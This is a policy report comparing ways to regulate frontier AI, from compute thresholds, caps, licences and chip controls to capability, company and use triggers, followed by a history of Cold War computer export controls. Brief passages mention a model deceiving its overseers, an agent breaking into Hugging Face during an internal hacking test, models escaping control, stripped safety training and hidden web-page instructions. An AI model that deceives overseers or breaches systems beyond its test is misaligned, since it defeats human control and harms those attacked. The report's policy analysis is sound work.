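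Heim and Koessler concede that each of these links is loose, and better algorithms weaken them over time. Abilities can also appear abruptly as a model's error falls. Versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could barely add or multiply until training reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when their scores jumped. Some researchers think such jumps come partly from marking every answer as simply right or wrong. Still, a developer who trains a larger model cannot be sure beforehand what it will be able to do. Pistillo and colleagues treat that uncertainty as a reason to use size to decide which models to examine more closely.

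A developer can also estimate how many operations training will take before it starts, when booking the chips. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text, and then by six. A model with a trillion weights that trains on 17 trillion tokens will take about 10^26 operations. Nobody can test the model's abilities at that stage, so a trigger based on compute is especially useful for precautions that must be in place during training, such as security against theft of the weights.

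With a given training method, a developer who uses less compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. A threshold based on test scores would be easier to avoid, since a developer could train a model to do badly on the particular test. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed, which Heim and Koessler regard as ordinary progress and not evasion. Whatever the developer's motive, the threshold could then miss models it was meant to cover.

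Outsiders can check the count without seeing the model. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, and their invoices contain no information about a customer's data or model design. On the figures used earlier, reaching 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million H100 chip-hours, even with every chip running constantly at peak speed. A customer that bought 5 million chip-hours and rented nothing elsewhere cannot have crossed the threshold. The check is weaker for developers that own their data centres, because no cloud company bills them for chip-hours.

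Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold applies to companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, half the estimate used in this report, mainly because they assume a more efficient run but also because they use a slightly lower price of $1.80 per chip-hour. By either estimate, the cost of notifying a government would be trivial in comparison. This addresses much of the worry about start-ups as long as the threshold stays near the frontier, but it does not address the cost of heavier duties.

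### Chips, data and algorithms

A government that wants to verify the numbers, or to enforce something stricter than a report, needs some control over the means of training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the main technical ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and chips. Several contributors, including Sastry, worked at OpenAI, which will not reassure people who think regulation suits the large laboratories, but the comparison doesn't depend on their affiliation.

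Data and algorithms are information. Once somebody publishes a training method, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, any number of people can use it at the same time, and nobody can take it back. Chips are physical objects, so a customer using a chip's full capacity leaves none for others, and whoever has the chip can shut a user out by disconnecting it. Officials can count chips and look up their speeds, whereas they have no good way to measure a research team's skill. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, before networking and cooling.

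Very few companies can make these chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics chips when Sastry and colleagues wrote. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that just three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have one to three manufacturers, with the nuclear trade, where each controlled dual-use item has 6 to 59 worldwide.

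Officials who know where AI chips are may still not know how they are being used. Most data centres run other work alongside AI, so officials would need information about customers' activities to tell the two apart. Sastry and colleagues list loss of privacy among the risks of their approach, along with leaks of commercial secrets, regulatory capture and a concentration of power in whoever controls the hardware. They would exclude consumer devices, small AI projects and non-AI chips, limit by law what regulators can ask for, and review the controls at least once a year. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than 1 in 400,000 of the chips produced in 2022, so the exclusion would cover nearly all chips. They acknowledge that the separation between AI chips and consumer chips may not last if developers learn to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

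Sastry and colleagues also explain why they would not regulate only the use of models, the approach Howard proposes. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a government has little chance of finding every copy, particularly after the weights are stolen or publicly released. Some harms also spread beyond the place where the model was used. If a model helps one person design a pathogen, others can pass on the design without using the model.

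### A first filter

None of these authors treats training compute as a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler call it "only a very crude proxy for risk" and conclude that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties attached to it should be. Compute should determine which developers have to notify the government and test their models, and the test results should determine which safeguards they need. A law can also base a few precautions on compute alone, provided that developers may drop them once tests show they are unnecessary.

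Other laws already use thresholds to decide what needs closer assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although reaching that number does not in itself make a platform dangerous. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it begins a full ecological assessment. Heim and Koessler thought that the EU's AI Act and Biden's executive order mostly followed the same principle.

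A compute threshold will miss some dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, according to Sastry and colleagues, and other biological models trained with similar compute might be useful to someone designing a pathogen. Pistillo and colleagues describe how researchers reversed MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to look for toxic molecules, and it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. Another team removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with one chip and $200. Biden's order tried to cover biological models with a lower threshold of 10^23 operations, but Heim and Koessler rely on other laws for most small models.

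These gaps matter less for a light reporting duty than they would for a licence. A government that collects reports on the largest models learns something useful even if it misses a few small, dangerous ones. Before making a company wait for permission, it needs a better reason to think that company's model is dangerous.

### Licences and caps

Some proposals would nevertheless attach much heavier rules to the same threshold. Pistillo and colleagues describe two from the United States. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King included a licence requirement before release, and the proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required a permit before anyone trained or released the highest-compute models. Belfield sketches a gradual route to similar rules. Companies would first notify the government of frontier training runs, later submit a risk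 assessment, and eventually wait for a regulator's approval, with a second approval required before release. Companies that refused oversight would be unable to accumulate the chips.

Advocates of a pause go further and propose international caps. An early paper, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a draft worldwide moratorium with principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight later proposals for international agreements, four of which include approval by an authority before training. Four also give numerical limits: the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025); the "pause button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025); *A Narrow Path* (Miotti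 and colleagues); and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre). The costs in the table use the same chip speed and price as before.

| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Lighter controls begin at | Compute cost of a run at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | $1.4 million |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | $14 million |
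| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | $1.4 billion |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | $1.4 billion |

The caps differ by a factor of a thousand. Miotti and colleagues would also limit the speed of machines to 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20. If those are peak speeds and chips run at 40% of their peak, a machine at the 10^19 limit would need almost eight years to perform 10^27 operations. Under Miotti and colleagues' plan, the speed limit would therefore stop most developers long before the cap on operations did.

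Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 operations because it was slightly below the compute used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, at 3 × 10^24. Developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the proposed cap. Since many of these models' weights were public, the treaty would not try to stop people from using them, but it would forbid anyone to improve them with more than 10^23 operations of post-training. Monitoring would start at 10^22, which they describe as about a week's work for sixteen H100s. The cap would forbid training runs of a size that companies had already completed without causing a catastrophe, so the case for it rests on what developers might do next.

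Al Ramiah and colleagues consider a trigger insufficient. After a trigger, the developer reports, somebody tests the model, and the government responds to the results. This protects people only if the tests find the danger and the response comes before the harm. They doubt that the tests would find it, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. The possible harms also include a permanent loss of human control, which no later penalty could repair. They want limits built into the chips to make dangerous training technically infeasible as well as illegal. Tests would have only a supporting role. If a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute, an expert panel could lower the compute cap.

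Heim and Koessler also think that present tests are imprecise, but they would use a rough count of compute to trigger an inquiry and let its findings determine what happens next. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that because an inquiry might miss a catastrophic ability, it should not be the last safeguard, and the limit has to apply before training. Which approach is better depends on how often tests would miss such an ability and how much useful work a cap would prevent. Al Ramiah and colleagues estimate neither, but they cite a forecast that laboratories could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028.

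A low cap also leads to further restrictions, because better algorithms would gradually make a limit on compute alone ineffective. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues therefore also restricts research into more efficient algorithms. Such a rule would cover ideas as well as large machines, so the critics' charge that governments want to police mathematics applies much more strongly to it than to a reporting threshold.

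A licensing official has to decide how much risk is acceptable, what evidence would show that a particular training run stays within that limit, and what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Reporting rules and caps don't require these decisions. If officials refuse applications when in doubt, the licence works much like a cap with exceptions, whereas if they approve them, it is close to slow registration. The number of operations determines only who has to apply.

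The evidence would be especially thin for a licence to train, because Belfield's regulator would have to assess a model that did not yet exist. The developer would submit a structured argument that the run was acceptably safe, like the safety cases for nuclear power plants. The argument would cover the model's expected abilities, the developer's security arrangements and its plans for testing. Belfield compares this with official approval for rocket launches and high-risk biological experiments. But the developer would have to argue largely from smaller models, and could easily miss an ability that appears suddenly at a larger scale.

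Belfield also thinks that sharing a risk assessment would add little to a company's burden, because companies already assess large runs internally. That is probably true of the paperwork, but on the earlier figures, waiting a month for an answer with 100,000 chips idle would cost about as much as the 10^26 run itself. A large company could use the chips for other work in the meantime, such as answering customers' questions. A newer company that had rented chips for a single training run would have far fewer other uses for them.

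## The case for regulating capabilities, companies or uses instead

An official who licenses a training run has to judge a model that does not exist yet. Several critics of compute thresholds accept that frontier AI needs rules, but would apply them when a test shows that a model can do something dangerous, when a company reaches a certain size, or when somebody uses a model in a field such as medicine or lending. Each of these triggers covers risks that a count of operations misses. They also take effect at very different times, and much of the disagreement among their supporters is about what can go wrong before the rules apply.

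### Capabilities

Under a capability threshold, officials name a danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and testers measure how much help a model gives. A developer whose model scores above a set level must add safeguards or withhold the model, regardless of how many operations it took to train. Such a rule could cover a small biology model, a model distilled from a stronger one, or a published model that others have stripped of its safety training, even if each took far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It would also exempt a very large model that turned out to have no dangerous capabilities.

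On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive included a capability threshold in a proposal for federal law. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and "pacing the frontier". Under the last, a government agency could block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety and security had not improved to match. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. In June, Amodei had named the dangers as cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

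Amodei's principles go well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic had circulated a month earlier. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to go to court to halt a model. According to Baker Botts, the danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and every other federal agency would lose any power to suspend a model. The principles would let the government itself block a model's release, training or internal use through "a well-defined administrative process". That is close to licensing power, although Amodei describes a power to intervene, without requiring developers to wait for approval.

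The weakness of any capability threshold is that nobody can test a model before training has produced one. Developers can test the versions they save during training, but a saved version that crosses the threshold is already a file that someone can steal. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a model's abilities are hardest to establish during training, and that some may be indeterminate until training ends or even afterwards.

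The result also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a rule applies to any model that can do a dangerous task at least half the time, and a model succeeds on 2% of its attempts, each independent of the others. A tester who allows one attempt records 2%. If the tester allows 35 attempts and counts the task as done if any of them works, the same model scores 51%, and with 100 attempts it scores 87%.

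The relevant figure depends on the danger. A hacker can see at once whether an attempt worked and can keep trying, so the higher figures are the realistic ones. Someone trying to grow a virus may lose weeks and money on each failure, so a 2% success rate is less useful. Testers can also raise the score by giving the model better tools, letting it reason for longer or training it not to refuse. To get comparable results, a regulator would therefore have to specify the testing effort as well as the score, and update both as people found ways to get better results from models.

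Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about how the rule would affect developers' own testing. If duties begin only when someone finds a dangerous ability, a company has a reason not to look for one, and for now the public depends on these companies to look. They would consider a trigger for clearly very dangerous abilities, but cautiously, because experts still disagree about which abilities those are and what would count as evidence of them.

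If testing is compulsory, companies can't avoid finding problems by not testing, but some would still test badly. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, notes that the big laboratories already test their models before release, so a legal requirement adds little unless a bad result has consequences. He also says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's SB 53 while keeping its own separate policy, and he expects that a determined company could game a required risk report. Outside testers with good access would help, but he finds that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

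Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports the power to block models but would not rely on capability thresholds to slow development. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Because so little is known about how to measure these risks, Lifland expects that decisions about blocking a model will unavoidably involve disputed judgement calls. A cap on research computing involves fewer such calls, but it also restricts harmless research.

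Others would set an absolute limit on capability. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI. OpenAI's leaders have proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Both ideas require a way to measure models against people. AI systems already outperform people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so lawmakers would have to say which abilities count and by how much.

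A capability threshold works best when another rule has already determined who has to be tested. Amodei's proposal takes this approach by placing duties on frontier AI companies regardless of what their latest model can do.

### Companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample legal text covers anyone whose spending on research and development of general-purpose AI exceeded $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or is planned to exceed it in the current one. Regulators can check this from the company's accounts and budget without having to settle what counts as training. Because planned spending counts, the duties can begin before the company has trained anything.

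Supporters of regulating companies justify this approach by comparing banks and insurers with drug makers. Drug law applies to the product, and each drug needs its own approval. That works because drugs take years to develop, and a pill that has left the factory does not usually become riskier because of something the manufacturer does later. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. American law therefore bases many of a bank's duties on its type and size.

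A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is more like a bank account than a pill, because its safety depends on the developer's continued monitoring. People keep finding new ways around its safeguards, and attackers hide instructions in web pages that it reads. Open-weight models fit this comparison less well. Once a developer has published the weights, its later conduct does little to protect anyone from the copies. Such a model is more like a pill, except that anyone with a copy can modify it.

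Rules for companies can also address dangers that rules about models cannot. Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples include a developer that lets a foreign state steal a valuable training method, one that fails to vet staff who then sabotage its security systems, and one that quietly abolishes an internal safety check. They also describe a developer with two models: a highly capable agent that has no secret knowledge of biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. A tester might not worry about either model alone, but someone using both could do more harm than with just one. Hundreds of small models, each trained with little computing power, could likewise do more harm together than separately.

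Developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain their models, so a law that requires a report on each new model has to define how much change makes a model new. A rule that regulates companies can avoid this problem by requiring developers to report regularly on any dangerous abilities they have found in models they are training, storing or selling, with an extra report before any decision likely to add a lot of capability.

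The obvious way to evade a spending threshold is to split the company and divide the spending among the parts. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in company, labour and banking law, and that an attempt would be easy to spot with only five to ten American firms at the frontier. They say they have no very good solution for dangerous abilities that spread to smaller firms, and suggest spending heavily on making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

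Falling costs will widen this gap. A fixed compute threshold covers more companies each year, but under a fixed spending threshold, a developer that spends $900 million a year stays exempt even as its money buys increasingly capable models. Legislators would have to lower the spending threshold to keep covering the same capabilities, although Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that legislators could track changes in company spending more easily than changes in training methods.

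Anthropic's proposal combines a company test with a model test. The developer must train very large models (above 10^25 operations in the October draft) and also exceed either $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending. Requiring both protects start-ups, but it gives up part of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want from a company rule, since a rich laboratory that ran thousands of small models together would not be covered if none of them exceeded the training threshold.

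Another proposal in Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of an AI system, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes. It would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Because the revenue has to come from that one system, a new model would have about a year before the law applied to it.

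The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers AI developers, not the businesses that use their models. As introduced, it would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. It grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have written existing federal programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In November Trahan published a summary of a revised version that would keep state laws that offer stronger protections. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and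 any bill not passed before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

Representative Pramila Jayapal takes the bank comparison much further. Under her National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework on 1 October and has not yet introduced as a bill, every AI company would need a public charter. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that Congress would have to approve companies worth $1 billion or more, while a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed the plan and compared AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must accept conditions set by the public before they can operate.

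This is a full licence, and it covers companies of any size. No compute threshold now in force goes nearly that far. A funding round could also move a company from the authority's list to Congress's without any change in what it does. The larger problem is that the framework does not define "AI company". If the phrase includes every firm that sells software with a trained model in it, the critics' warning about a National Committee on Spreadsheets would be fair. Ball and Ramakrishnan start from the same comparison with banks but take no position on how strict the rules should be, so the comparison can justify regulating companies without justifying a charter.

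### Uses

Governor Gavin Newsom gave two main reasons for vetoing SB 1047 in September 2024, and only one of them favours regulating uses. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even a large model's basic functions. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A capability test would address this second objection better than a rule on uses. Newsom agreed with the bill's supporters that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

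American law already regulates many uses of AI without needing to define it. The FDA regulates software sold to diagnose or treat patients, and it reviews the evidence for riskier products before they go on sale. A lender that turns down an applicant must give the specific reasons, even if it cannot explain its own model. Car makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall of those that do not. A legislature that regulates by use can therefore choose how strict to be, from prior review of riskier medical software to correction after the fact for cars.

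Rules on specific uses catch harms that compute thresholds are certain to miss. A bank's credit scorecard, for example, uses too little compute to reach a threshold, but it can wrongly deny thousands of people a loan. The regulator in each field also knows what a bad outcome looks like, so nobody has to predict what a future model will be able to do.

Regulating uses can impose higher compliance costs than it seems to, because users far outnumber developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to things such as jobs, loans or health care. A company that advertised a job on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because an algorithm would have decided who saw the advertisement.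 A court could have read the bill more sensibly, but the company would have had to wait for the ruling and answer questions about the model that only the developer could answer.

The more serious problem is that some of the worst harms would come before any regulated use. A thief who copies the weights from a developer's servers can get the model before a hospital or bank buys it. If a model learns during training to deceive the people who oversee it, it may also deceive its users, who will have little chance of noticing.

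OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far. An agent running on OpenAI models, including one the company had not released, broke in during an internal test of hacking ability. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, would probably not have covered it, because the bill applies to systems that an operator offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam has been pushing to add rules on containing models to a different bill, the FRONTIER Act. Such rules would at least apply to the laboratory.

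Supporters of use rules can point out that hacking is already a crime, wherever the hacker's software was running, and that a company whose negligence causes damage can be sued. Amodei wants to leave that liability in place. But a lawsuit is a poor remedy for a stolen model, because the court cannot order a thief in another country to delete the copies.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on how California should regulate frontier AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which resulted from that request, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and takes no side on any bill. It advises policymakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing a measure, which could be operations in training or the number of people a model affects. It also recommends letting officials change the threshold number and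 replace the measure when it stops working. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues were wary of generic thresholds based on a developer's size. They thought training compute was the most attractive of the measures based on cost, but best combined with other measures.

By this reasoning, a single law could use several triggers. A duty to secure the model's weights has to start early, so planned compute or spending is a suitable trigger, while a duty to report accidents could depend on how many people use the model. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months after the report came out, partly follows this approach by adding a revenue test to the 10^26 threshold for its heavier duties.

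### One developer under each rule

Larkspur, an invented company, spends $300 million a year on AI research, earns $40 million and is worth $3 billion. In February 2027 it starts training a general-purpose model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $56 million at the prices used earlier. Training ends in April. In May, testers find the 2% success rate on a dangerous task described above, which is below the law's 50% capability threshold. In June, Larkspur's engineers begin using the model for their own work, and a thief copies the weights. In September, the company offers hospitals a version that reads X-rays. The table assumes that all these rules are in force.

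| Rule | Is Larkspur covered? | From when | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | Yes, if it plans to sell in Europe | Within two weeks of knowing that the run will pass 10^25 | Larkspur counts, and the Commission can check |
| American state laws, above 10^26 operations | No | Never | Larkspur counts |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text, above $1 billion in research | No | Never | Larkspur's accounts |
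| Jayapal's charter, company worth $1 billion or more | Yes | Before it can operate | Congress |
| Capability threshold | Yes if testers allow at least 35 attempts, otherwise no | May | The testers and the agency that set the threshold |
| Medical device law | Yes, but only for the X-ray reader | September | The FDA |

The thief gets the model three months before the FDA has any reason to look at Larkspur. The European rule and the charter would both apply by then. The capability threshold would apply only if the testers had been persistent, and in that case Larkspur would have had about a month to improve its security.

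If a company that spent $5 billion a year on research had trained the same model, Ball and Ramakrishnan's rule would have covered the company from the start, including its staff vetting and handling of trade secrets. If Larkspur had instead published a distilled copy made with 5 × 10^23 operations, the copy would have fallen below the upper European threshold, and the capability threshold would have applied only if someone had thought such a small model worth testing.

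## Has a computer ever needed a licence? Export controls from the Cold War to 2026

Export controls are a large exception to the claim that no government has ever required a licence to compute. For decades, American companies have needed permission to sell fast computers to certain countries. From the early 1990s, officials defined "fast" by how many operations a machine could perform in a second, and they had to keep updating that threshold as ordinary computers got faster every year. No other rule this similar to a compute threshold has lasted long enough to show how such thresholds hold up over time.

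### Licensing by speed

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, traces the controls on computer exports to CoCom, a committee that the United States and its allies formed in 1949 to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. Its members kept a common list of restricted goods and could block one another's sales. Supercomputers were easy to police at first, because few existed and American firms made almost all of them. In 1984 the United States and Japan, by then the two main makers, agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries, communist or not. CoCom closed in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, still has a common list, but each member decides for itself what to sell.

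The American rules measured computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Like FLOP/s, MTOPS measures speed, so the rules never limited how much calculation a buyer did with a machine. Engineers calculated the figure from a computer's design instead of timing the computer on real programs. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, explained in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher figure meant greater raw speed but not necessarily better performance on a given task.

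In 1992 the Commerce Department defined a supercomputer as a machine faster than 195 MTOPS, and exporting one required a licence. It raised the figure to 1,500 in 1994, and in January 1996 it made the threshold depend on the buyer's country. *Export Controls* (1999), a GAO report, describes the four tiers. Sales to Western Europe, Japan and the rest of tier 1 needed no licence. For tier 2, which covered much of Latin America, Africa, Asia and Eastern Europe, the threshold was 10,000 MTOPS. For the 50 countries in tier 3, including China, Russia, India and Israel, it was 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya, were essentially forbidden.

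Exporters also needed a licence for a computer of any speed if they knew the buyer would use it for work on weapons of mass destruction.

Officials based these figures mostly on what buyers could already get elsewhere. The Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce Department office in charge, told Congress in 1997 that it could not stop the spread of computers below about 4,000 MTOPS, and that below 7,000 a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, for example, engineers designed the F-22, then the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray supercomputer that ran at 958 MTOPS. The export threshold therefore marked the speed above which sellers were still few enough to police, not the speed at which a computer became dangerous.

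Even that was difficult. In 1997 a Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute, after a distributor in Hong Kong had allegedly sold it without a licence. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the rules. In November 1997 Congress responded by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in tier 3. The sale could go ahead unless one of several departments objected within ten days, in which case the exporter had to apply for a licence. In the terms used earlier, this was registration that turned into licensing after an objection.

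The step created a lot of paperwork. Producers reported exporting 91 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries in the 15 months to March 1997. Between November 1997 and August 1999, the government approved 4,092 such exports, including 1,924 to China. Only 141 of the 4,092, or 3.4%, required a licence. Some of the growth came from rising demand, but 2,000 MTOPS was also becoming an ordinary speed.

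### Seven revisions in eight years

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counted seven revisions of the threshold since 1993, which together raised it nearly a thousandfold. The first two rows of the table give the definition of a supercomputer, and the others give the level above which a sale to tier 3 needed a licence. The dates come from GAO, from McLoughlin and Fergusson, and from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006). (The Bureau of Export Administration took that name, usually shortened to BIS, in 2002.)

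| From | Threshold | Lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | About 2 years |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | 23 months |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers; 2,000 for military | 3½ years |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS civilian; 6,500 military, from January 2000 | 6 months |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS civilian | 8 months |
| October 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for both | 3 months |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | 13 months |
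| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 4 years |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New unit |

How long a threshold lasts depends on how far it sits above the speed of ordinary machines. If chips double in speed every 18 months, as the bureau assumed in 1997, ordinary chips reach a threshold *k* times their current speed in 18 × log₂(*k*) months. Small chips in 1997 ran at up to 1,300 MTOPS, so the 2,000 threshold had 11 months left and the 7,000 threshold had 44. Manufacturers reached the thresholds sooner by putting several chips into one machine. By October 1999 a computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon chips, each running at only 1,283 MTOPS, ran at 8,983, well over the civilian threshold of 7,000 that had applied until July. The 190,000 threshold left much more room, at about 29 times the speed of Intel's new Itanium server chip.

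From July 1999 to March 2002 the civilian threshold rose 27-fold, while Intel's fastest chips became only about four times as fast. Even so, most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, and some of those speeds would have required a licence for export to a Chinese university in 1996.

### The Power Mac G4

In the autumn of 1999, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop computer exceeded the old military threshold, which was also the threshold for notifying the government of civilian sales. GAO listed its 400 MHz chip at 2,469 MTOPS. To sell one in a tier 3 country, a seller had to notify the government and wait for any objection if the buyer was a civilian, or apply for a licence if the buyer was military. That is a small burden on the seller of a supercomputer with one known customer, but a shop cannot do it for every desktop. According to an Associated Press report quoted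 in MacRumors' *Apple's Super Computer* (2000), Apple could not market the G4 in more than 50 countries until January 2000.

Apple used the export controls on its Power Mac G4 in an advertisement. The narration, quoted in Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, said that the US government had classified a personal computer as a weapon, and called Pentium PCs "harmless". The controls required notice for exports to civilian buyers rather than banning them, although Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* describes them as a ban. For a mass-market product, the notice requirement had much the same effect as a ban.

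President Clinton had announced a higher threshold in July, before the G4 went on sale, but the 1997 law delayed the change until 180 days after a report to Congress, which meant late January. In the Federal Register (1999) of 3 August, the administration declared that computers of 6,500 MTOPS or less were "uncontrollable", but the existing controls stayed in force for almost six months more. Motorola, which made the chip, expected a 4,630 MTOPS version by July 2000. At that rate the G4 would have passed 6,500 MTOPS by about the end of that year. Congress later cut the wait to 60 days, and in *High Performance Computers* (2001) the Commerce Department promised a review every six months.

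A threshold on total computation is much less likely to cover a desktop by accident. At the working speed used earlier in this report, a single H100 would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. Even if chips kept doubling in speed every 18 months, a single chip couldn't do this in a month for about 25 years.

### GAO's objections

In December 2000, GAO's *Export Controls* called the system "ineffective" because it licensed machines one at a time. A buyer could link slower computers that needed no licence into a cluster. People had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, two and a half times the threshold of 28,000 that the President had just announced. One of GAO's photographs shows a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Government and industry experts told GAO that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which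 computers should need a licence. A Commerce Department advisory committee had examined three alternatives, but none dealt with clusters.

GAO also objected to the reasons the White House gave for each increase. The 1997 law required the President to report on the military uses of the computers newly freed from control and on how those uses would affect national security. The White House mainly argued that such machines were widely available. GAO said in 1999 that it could not assess the new levels because the President's report had not defined its key terms.

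The evidence on availability was also wrong in 2002. The President had justified raising the threshold to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 Itanium chips would be widely available early that year, and had named ten companies. GAO contacted them and found that only Unisys was making such a server. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for the increase, and officials had not checked it independently.

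These criticisms are in some tension. In 2000 GAO said the controls failed because buyers could build computers they were not allowed to buy. In 2002 it objected that a higher threshold would let them buy machines they had trouble building. Both can be true, because a cluster's total speed is a poor guide to how well it handles a problem whose parts must constantly exchange data. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that a cluster was harder to operate than to build. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that clusters did not match a single high-performance machine, though the State Department still thought clustering had made the controls unworkable. MTOPS ratings could not settle the disagreement, because machines with very different abilities could have the same rating.

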